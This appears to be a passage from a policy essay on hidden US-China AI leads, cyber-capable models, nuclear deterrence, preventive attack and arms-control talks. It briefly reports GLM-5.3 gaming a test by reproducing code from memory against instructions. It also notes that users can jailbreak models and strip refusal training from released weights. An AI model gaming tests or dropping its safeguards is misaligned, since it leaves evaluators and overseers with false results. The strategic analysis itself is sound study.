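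Analysts often measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how long ago the best American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put this lag at about eight months in May. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* cites a lower estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI gives an average since 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites more recent figures.

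| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026, via NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models and the best closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026, via Tom's Hardware | All open-weight models and the best models | 3 to 6 months |
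| Epoch AI, autumn 2026, via Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Other measures make the United States and China look almost equal. The top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026 in Stanford University's AI Index, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October.

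Two models can have a small percentage gap in test scores even when one lags the other by several months, because scores bunch together when a test is easy for every leading model. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics, but on an unpublished programming test, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

CAISI also combined its tests into one scale, on which 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800. If DeepSeek had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance, so an eight-month gap can mean a large difference in capability.

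The size of the measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model looked only about two months behind on the tests that the company chose to report. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure more convincing, though it belongs to a government with a stake in the answer. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's finding that the gap was widening with an independent index that showed it staying roughly constant. The British institute thought the gap had narrowed since 2025.

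### Unreleased models

All these estimates leave out unreleased models. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, that China has such models and that the real gap may therefore be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

The gap between released models can differ from the gap between the models each country actually has, depending on how long each holds its models back. Suppose released Chinese models trail American ones by seven months. If American laboratories wait six months before releasing a model and Chinese ones wait one, the actual gap is 7 + 6 − 1 = 12 months. If the Americans wait one month and the Chinese six, it is two months.

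Little is known about these delays. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks of extra safety testing. In November 2026, more than half a year after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, Anthropic still had not released it to the general public. But Anthropic released other strong models in the meantime, so its public models were not half a year behind its private ones in every respect.

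Some Americans fear that China has a "secret advantage" that public tests miss. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks most such fears are ill-informed. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. American experts cited by Hindustan Times think China is several years behind in making those chips.

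China's shortage of chips makes a large hidden Chinese lead unlikely but does not rule out surprises. A laboratory may find a method that needs fewer chips, and photographs would not reveal it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes the stir in June when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which seemed to match a leading American model at carrying out long tasks. A hidden American lead is probably more plausible, since American companies have more computing power and keep more of their work closed.

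### Capabilities announced but withheld

In 2026 American companies began announcing AI capabilities that they would not sell to everyone. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive security work. A rival could learn from the announcement that the model existed and roughly what it was good at, but not which flaws it had found in the rival's own systems.

According to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026), Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. Zhou had a commercial reason to be alarmed, since he sells protection against cyberattacks. But Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security and has no such commercial reason, also named Mythos, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a sign of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, though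 he did not claim that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Because Beijing knew from the announcements what kind of capability to look for, any secret that remained was at most a shallow one.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level on its scale of cyber risk. The company released a version that refuses advanced cyber requests and limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Withholding only these functions hides less than withholding the whole model, because a rival can use the released version for ordinary programming and guess from its skill what the restricted functions can do.

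The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American codebreaking and much of the country's cyber espionage, has tested versions of the AI model Mythos for defence and attack. According to Hindustan Times, the agency has used the model to look for weaknesses in American military networks and in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In August, it was still testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks.

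China can learn from such reports that the NSA is probing its networks with a new tool, but not whether the tool works. The NSA may not have known either at that point, in which case neither government had private information about it. The hidden advantage begins when the NSA learns from its tests whether the tool works and Beijing still doesn't know.

By November 2026, Chinese developers were also holding back capabilities. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models. Alibaba also released its latest flagship model without the files needed to run it independently. The Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

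American testers can infer that these companies could have released something more dangerous, but not how much more dangerous, because a company may have withheld a stronger version or never finished building one. Public tests of Chinese cyber skills are therefore likely to become less informative.

### The difficulty of proving a lead

A state that wanted to prove its lead could publish test results, but these depend heavily on the test setup. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports average scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

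The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so Chinese officials using the public versions could not easily check the result. The apparent lead can also vary widely with the test. In September Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Yet the research company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a separate assessment that was not identical. A government could therefore cite Anthropic's figures to dismiss the American lead or Irregular's to exaggerate it.

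A model may also score well without doing the work a test is meant to measure. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by repeatedly reproducing computer code from memory, despite explicit instructions not to.

To prove its lead, the United States could let Chinese experts use an unrestricted model, but they might then copy it through distillation. This means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. American security agencies said on 8 September 2026 that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models this way, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that the American lead could grow to nine months if American companies curbed distillation.

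A state could prove its lead most convincingly by breaking into one of its rival's protected networks and showing the rival what it had done. But the rival's engineers would then look for the flaw and fix it. The state could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the flaw's details, a string of characters that would later prove it had known them when it published the hash. The hash would persuade nobody until the state revealed the flaw.

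A demonstration on known flaws, like the Chrome test, reveals no secrets but proves less. In another test, the institutes used a simulated company network with no active defenders, so even a model that takes over that whole network may fail against a military network.

A country can lead in the laboratory without leading militarily. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to six months almost meaningless for military purposes, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Suppose the United States gets a capable model seven months before China but needs 36 months to put it into service, while China needs 24. China would have its model in service five months before the United States. Cyber operations may be an exception, since an intelligence agency can run a model against a network without re-equipping an army.

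### When an AI can prove its owner's strength

A trusted AI might seem to solve the problem of proof, but it could make some states worse off. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, published that October, describe an AI that knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it in public. The attacker starts out thinking that both are equally likely. In each cell below, the defender's payoff comes first and the attacker's second:

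| | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender is strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Defender is weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. It chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether it is strong or weak. With the AI, a strong defender's strength becomes public, so the attacker does not attack and the defender gets 3. But when no strength is revealed, the attacker now infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, so a weak defender gets −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

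This is the unravelling argument again, and its result is harsh for the weak. The result depends on the AI choosing what to reveal after it learns the truth. If the AI could commit beforehand to staying silent, the defender would still get 2.

Mattsson and colleagues built the example to show that such a loss is possible, not that it is typical. But with the same payoffs, the AI helps the defender on average if the attacker initially puts the chance that the defender is strong below one in four. Such an attacker would launch a major attack anyway, so exposure does a weak defender no further harm, while proof of strength raises a strong defender's payoff from 0 to 3. An unseen AI lead is closer to this case, because the rival hardly suspects it.

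In another of their examples, the AI advises the defender privately. The defender must guess which of two equally likely situations it is in, or decline to guess. Without the AI, it declines and gets a payoff of 3. With the AI, it always guesses correctly, but the attacker knows this and changes tactics, so the defender gets 2, less than it would without the AI. The payoffs imply that the defender would get 4 if the attacker did not know about the AI, so the AI helps the defender only if it is secret.

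Both examples assume that nobody doubts what the AI reveals. Washington and Beijing have no such AI, and neither is likely to trust one that the other built. The first example also assumes that a strong defender stays strong after disclosure, which is plausible for computing power but not for a secret way into a network.

### Copying and countering an AI lead

Green and Long's theory turns on whether a state has a substitute for a capability and how well its rival could counter it. With AI, it matters at least as much how quickly the rival could copy it. The parts of an AI lead differ widely in these respects:

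| Part of the lead | How quickly a rival could copy it | Whether learning of it helps a rival counter it | Clandestine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Over years | Very little | No |
| General quality of models | Recently, about 4 to 8 months | Only in a general way | Mostly not |
| Training methods | Quickly, if it learns the details | Very little | Yes, because of copying |
| Particular software flaws and ways into networks | It may find the same ones itself | Yes, sometimes within days | Yes |
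| Military use | Probably over years | Yes, if it learns specific plans | In part |

These are rough judgements, and the speed of copying could change if American companies prevent distillation or China gets more chips.

The specific software flaws a state has found are the most secret part of its lead, but a state with a good model may soon replace any flaw it discloses. A rival's best response is to search its own software with its own model, even a weaker one. If an American model can find 100 flaws in a Chinese network and a Chinese model finds and fixes 90 of them, the United States loses most of its advantage, though an attacker may need only one of the remaining ten. The rival only needs to know that such models exist to start searching, and it has known this since Anthropic announced Mythos.

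A state loses less by revealing general model quality, since the rival will probably catch up with any given model soon anyway. In the earlier 20-year calculation, disclosure was worthwhile only if the rival needed about nine years to respond. If the advantage would last only seven months, disclosure is worthwhile under the same assumptions once the rival needs more than about three months. A laboratory that already has a better model in training gives up even less.

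## What an unseen AI lead would do to the risk of war

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are rivals and one, the leader, has an unseen AI lead. The rival knows the leader's AI is good but underestimates how good. How that secret affects the risk of war depends largely on whether the lead threatens the rival's nuclear weapons.

### Disputes over ordinary stakes

In the earlier nuclear example, each side lost 60 by going to war and the prize was worth 100. That loss is too small for most disputes, since losing one large city would outweigh a trade rule or an uninhabited island. Suppose instead that each side would lose 500 in an all-out nuclear war. Even if the leading side were certain to win, it would end up with 100 − 500 = −400, so both sides would rather give up the whole prize than fight. Every possible division is then inside the bargaining range, and no mistake about relative strength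 can make either government choose such a war on purpose.

A limited war is easier to start than an all-out one. Suppose both sides expect a conventional war over an island to cost them 10 each, with a 4% chance that it turns nuclear and costs them another 500 each. That chance adds 20 to each side's expected cost. If a secret AI lead would raise the leader's chance of winning from 30% to 70%, the rival gambles on a harsh offer whenever it puts the chance that the lead exists below 40%. Without the danger of escalation, the threshold would be two thirds. The danger makes the rival more careful, but it will still gamble if it thinks a large AI lead is unlikely.

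AI may make such mistakes more common. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and tests of it are imprecise. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer networks, so both sides might expect to do well. The rival could not prove that it had this access without losing it. This is still conjecture, but it fits the private-information argument closely.

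### When the lead threatens the rival's second strike

The calculation changes if AI reduces the leader's own losses in a nuclear war. Suppose the leader holds half of a prize worth 100. A surprise nuclear strike would win the other half, but the leader would lose 10 if the rival could not retaliate and 510 if the rival could. Even a government that cared only about its own losses would prefer peace unless it had at least a 92% chance of stopping all retaliation. If the leader would lose 5,000 from retaliation, which may be more realistic for attacks on several cities, it would need a chance above 99%.

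Winter-Levy and Lalwani, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubt that AI can give a state this much confidence. AI might help a state find its rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, disable the networks that pass on launch orders, or shoot down the missiles that survive. But the rival can hide a launcher under a bridge or in a tunnel. China and Russia could also respond to better tracking with jammers, decoys, faster vehicles and nets over roads, or use AI to feed false data to American intelligence.

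Submarines are hard to find because they are getting quieter while the oceans are getting noisier, false alarms are common, and a navy can keep its submarines in protected waters near home. An attacker would have to destroy hundreds of targets on land, at sea and in the air at almost the same time.

China has about 620 warheads, so a strike that destroyed 99% of them would leave six. If missile defences had an 80% chance of stopping each one, there would still be roughly a three in four chance that at least one got through. Some Chinese warheads can't reach the United States, but even if only half could, the chance would be about one in two. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon has also argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks).

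These arguments assume that the rival responds in time. Secrecy weakens the main safeguard against a disarming strike, because a rival that underestimates the leader's AI has less reason to protect its weapons. Decoys and quieter submarines still offer some protection, since they help against any improvement in tracking, even one the rival has not discovered. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI might eventually improve so fast that rivals would struggle to respond.

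If the leader could disarm its rival and the rival didn't know, the rival might stand firm in a crisis because it trusted weapons that no longer protected it. Telling the rival would remove that danger but create another. Suppose the rival receives a warning of attack that may be false, and launching on a false warning would do it 100 units of harm. If it expects most of its weapons to survive, waiting through a real attack would do it only 10 units of harm, so it should launch only if it is more than 91% sure that the attack is real. If it expects to lose nearly all of them, waiting might do it 100 units of harm, and it would launch once it was more than 50% sure. The threshold would fall just as far if the rival wrongly believed that the leader could disarm it.

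### Chinese fears about American AI

Chris Buckley of the New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies for a report published on 23 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, relays his main finding, that Chinese military researchers think AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two of these researchers, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that AI could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

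According to United Daily News in *China's 620 Nuclear Warheads May Not Be Safe*, the 90-second figure comes from a hypothetical scenario. The Taiwanese newspaper also quotes Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, who says China fears that the United States could strike any weapon as soon as it left its hiding place or began to move. Such strikes would threaten the mobile launchers that Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider hardest to destroy.

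The report is good evidence of what some Chinese researchers fear, but not of what American AI can do. *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026), a Beninese newspaper article, notes that the report includes no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already locate China's missiles. Military researchers may also emphasise threats to win funding.

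Some of these fears are older than today's AI models. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, cites Chinese articles from 2018 and 2019 that warned about precise conventional weapons and improved American tracking. China may overestimate what American AI can do against its nuclear forces. If so, the danger comes from an advantage China imagines, not one the United States is hiding. The truth would reassure China, but the United States would struggle to prove that it had no secret way to find the missiles.

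China is already making its forces harder to destroy. Its nuclear arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) draws on Chinese sources to argue that, since the 1960s, the size of the force has depended on how China's leaders view their main adversary. On this reading, China is responding to the United States rather than racing for parity.

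*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China is still developing three new fields of missile silos. Silos are easy to find, but each one adds a target that an attacker has to hit. Xi Jinping began the expansion about ten years ago, so AI can't be the original reason for it, but AI may be a reason to continue.

These countermeasures make an American first strike less attractive, but they also alarm Washington. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names American worries about China's build-up as one of the main obstacles to extending it. China's fears about its arsenal may also make Beijing less willing to accept limits.

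### Whether the rival would attack the leader's AI project

A rival that fears losing its deterrent may attack the leader's AI project before it succeeds. This is another case of the commitment problem, since the leader cannot easily make a credible promise not to use what it builds.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, hope that the threat of sabotage can keep the peace. They describe mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. A government that expected this response would have little reason to seek dominance through AI.

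Rivals can't sabotage a training run they don't know about, so the threat of sabotage won't deter a leader that expects to keep its project hidden. A rival that can see a data centre but not what it is used for may wait too long or attack a civilian project. Debs and Monteiro studied the same problem with suspected weapons programmes.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the threat of attack is a reason not to race at all. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this. If so, a race for it invites attack unless the rival thinks it can win the race itself or the leader can hide its progress. They think hiding is unlikely to work because a rival can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the activity of researchers. A rival with spies inside the project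 may steal the research and keep pace, but one without spies has more reason to attack.

This argument is weaker if AI strengthens armies gradually or if nuclear deterrence survives it, because the rival then has much less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Those players may have assumed that the winner of the race would dominate, so the game is weak evidence of what governments that doubt this would do.

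Others think a preventive attack is unlikely. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examined the risk in a 2025 RAND working paper. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) compare several writers' views of the risk, placing Burdette and his colleagues at the low extreme and Hendrycks and his at the high one.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war over AI activity that looks harmless. They argue that superintelligence is still theoretical and that policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks also might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power.

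War would still be possible. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw that its rival's AI was improving itself very rapidly. The United States and China could also fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous even if neither side had planned to attack the other's laboratories.

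A rough calculation helps explain why estimates vary widely. Suppose the rival thinks that losing its independence would be as bad as nuclear war. Suppose also that an attack on the leader's data centres has a 20% chance of causing nuclear war, and a 50% chance of stopping the project if it doesn't. Attacking is the lesser risk only if the rival sees more than about a 33% chance that the project would end its independence. If the attack has a 30% chance of causing nuclear war and otherwise only a 20% chance of stopping the project, the threshold rises to 68%.

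Anyone who thinks that AI projects are hard to stop, or that AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence, should expect few attacks. A lead makes an attack less likely while it stays secret, because the rival's estimate of the threat stays low. But if the rival suddenly discovers the lead, its estimate may rise high enough to prompt an attack before the two governments have had time to talk.

### What racers know about each other

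Openness about progress may also affect how recklessly states race, even if nobody attacks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines each team's skill, and each team chooses how many safety precautions to take, which slow it down. The team with the highest skill after subtracting its precautions wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

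The model also includes enmity between the teams. With full enmity, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. With half enmity, it values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. For two teams whose skill is equally likely to be anywhere within a given range, the model's assumptions imply these chances of disaster:

| | Neither team knows anyone's skill, even its own | Each knows only its own skill | Both know both skills |
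|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, and dropping all precautions can make up for any gap in skill | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Full enmity, and dropping all precautions makes up for at most half the largest gap | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, and dropping all precautions can make up for any gap in skill | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In their examples, the danger rises most when each team learns its own skill. Also learning the rival's skill can raise the danger, lower it or leave it unchanged. Two teams that discover they are close will cut precautions to get ahead, while a team that discovers it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

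Real AI developers know a good deal about their own models, so the last two columns matter most for deciding what to disclose. Those columns do not support a general rule that secrecy makes a race safer. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examine when information about rivals raises the risk and when it lowers it.

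Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model also leaves out war. In the model, the disaster is an accident, and a losing team can cut precautions but cannot attack the winner. If a leader revealed a very large lead, the rival might stop taking risks to catch up. But the rival would also lose hope of winning, and Katzke and Futerman give that hope as one reason a rival might not attack.

### Showing intentions as well as strength

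A state that reveals its AI lead may frighten its rival, so it also has to show what it will do with that lead. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. A rival would fear for its survival only if it believed that AI can give one state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that the United States would use it against the rival.

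Suppose the rival puts the chances of these at 80%, 50% and 70%. Multiplied together, they give a 28% chance that the rival will lose its independence because of the American project, which is below the example's one in three threshold for attacking. If the United States then reveals its lead and the rival becomes certain that the project is on track, the chance doubles to 56% and the rival attacks. To bring it back to 28%, the United States would have to halve the rival's estimate of the chance that the United States would use the advantage, from 70% to 35%.

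Promises alone would do little to reassure a rival, because a hostile leader would make them too. Spending money on reassurance has the same weakness. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 100 to a restrained leader and 300 to an aggressive one, which would go on to dominate its rival. The aggressive leader would then pay any price that the restrained one would pay, so the rival could not tell them apart by an ordinary costly signal.

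Patell and Guest think that a penalty for breaking the promise is more likely to work. The leader could put assets in escrow with a third party, who would return them only if the leader kept its word. In the example, an aggressive leader gains 200 more than a restrained one, so losing more than 200 would remove its reason to break the promise. But a state that dominated the world might not miss the assets, and the third party might be unable to hold on to them. The leading state might also get a new government, or its existing government might become more aggressive once it had the power.

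The United States could also have AI developers include respect for other countries' sovereignty in their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want a model to behave. This would show something about American intentions, but the rival could not easily check whether the government also had a model without these limits. Users can also get models to break their developers' rules, and anyone with a model's files can cheaply remove much of its training to refuse requests.

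Patell and Guest conclude that reassuring a rival is difficult if it is certain that the United States will get overwhelming power. It is easier if the rival has doubts, because several weak measures together may keep its fear below the point at which it would attack. They argue that governments should compare restraint with the alternatives, but don't claim that it is the best policy.

If a state with an unseen lead suddenly promises not to dominate others with AI, the promise itself suggests that it may soon be able to. Such a promise would probably reveal less if several governments made it before any of them had a large lead. It would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as part of American state power.

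### Inspection and the talks so far

Inspections might reassure a rival when promises can't. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control agreements usually fail because of a tradeoff between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to know that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat its forces. If no level of access satisfies both conditions, the two states may prefer an arms race.

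Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and that are used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that this describes AI in general, so they think a treaty covering all AI would probably fail. They are more hopeful about a ban on developing superintelligence, because current methods would require the largest data centres. These are already visible to satellites, so checking them would reveal little. States could also keep the computers used to train superintelligence separate from those that run military AI.

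They add that inspection need not be very reliable, because both sides would prefer that neither races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But this result depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. If it were more than 10, a state would race even if it was certain that its rival would not.

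Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that cheaper training would make hidden projects easier. Counting data centres also reveals only the part of an AI lead that a rival can already see. Inspectors would have to test the leader's models to learn how good they are at cyberattacks. To learn which of the rival's networks the models had already entered, inspectors would need the secret that makes the access useful. Inspection could therefore help enforce a limit on very large AI projects without revealing an existing hidden advantage.

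Washington and Beijing have only begun to address these problems in official talks. In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but no formal talks on the subject followed. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported.

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. United Daily News reports that the three leaders did not discuss AI in nuclear weapons at the summit. Both accounts may be right, since Trump and Xi could have agreed on a general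 principle separately.

A promise of human control limits how a state may use its AI but does not show how capable that AI is. The incident channel could help with a more immediate danger. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports American and Chinese experts' warning that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving one government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The other government could use the channel to say that it had not ordered the interference, but would find that harder to prove if it had secretly been inside the same network for months.
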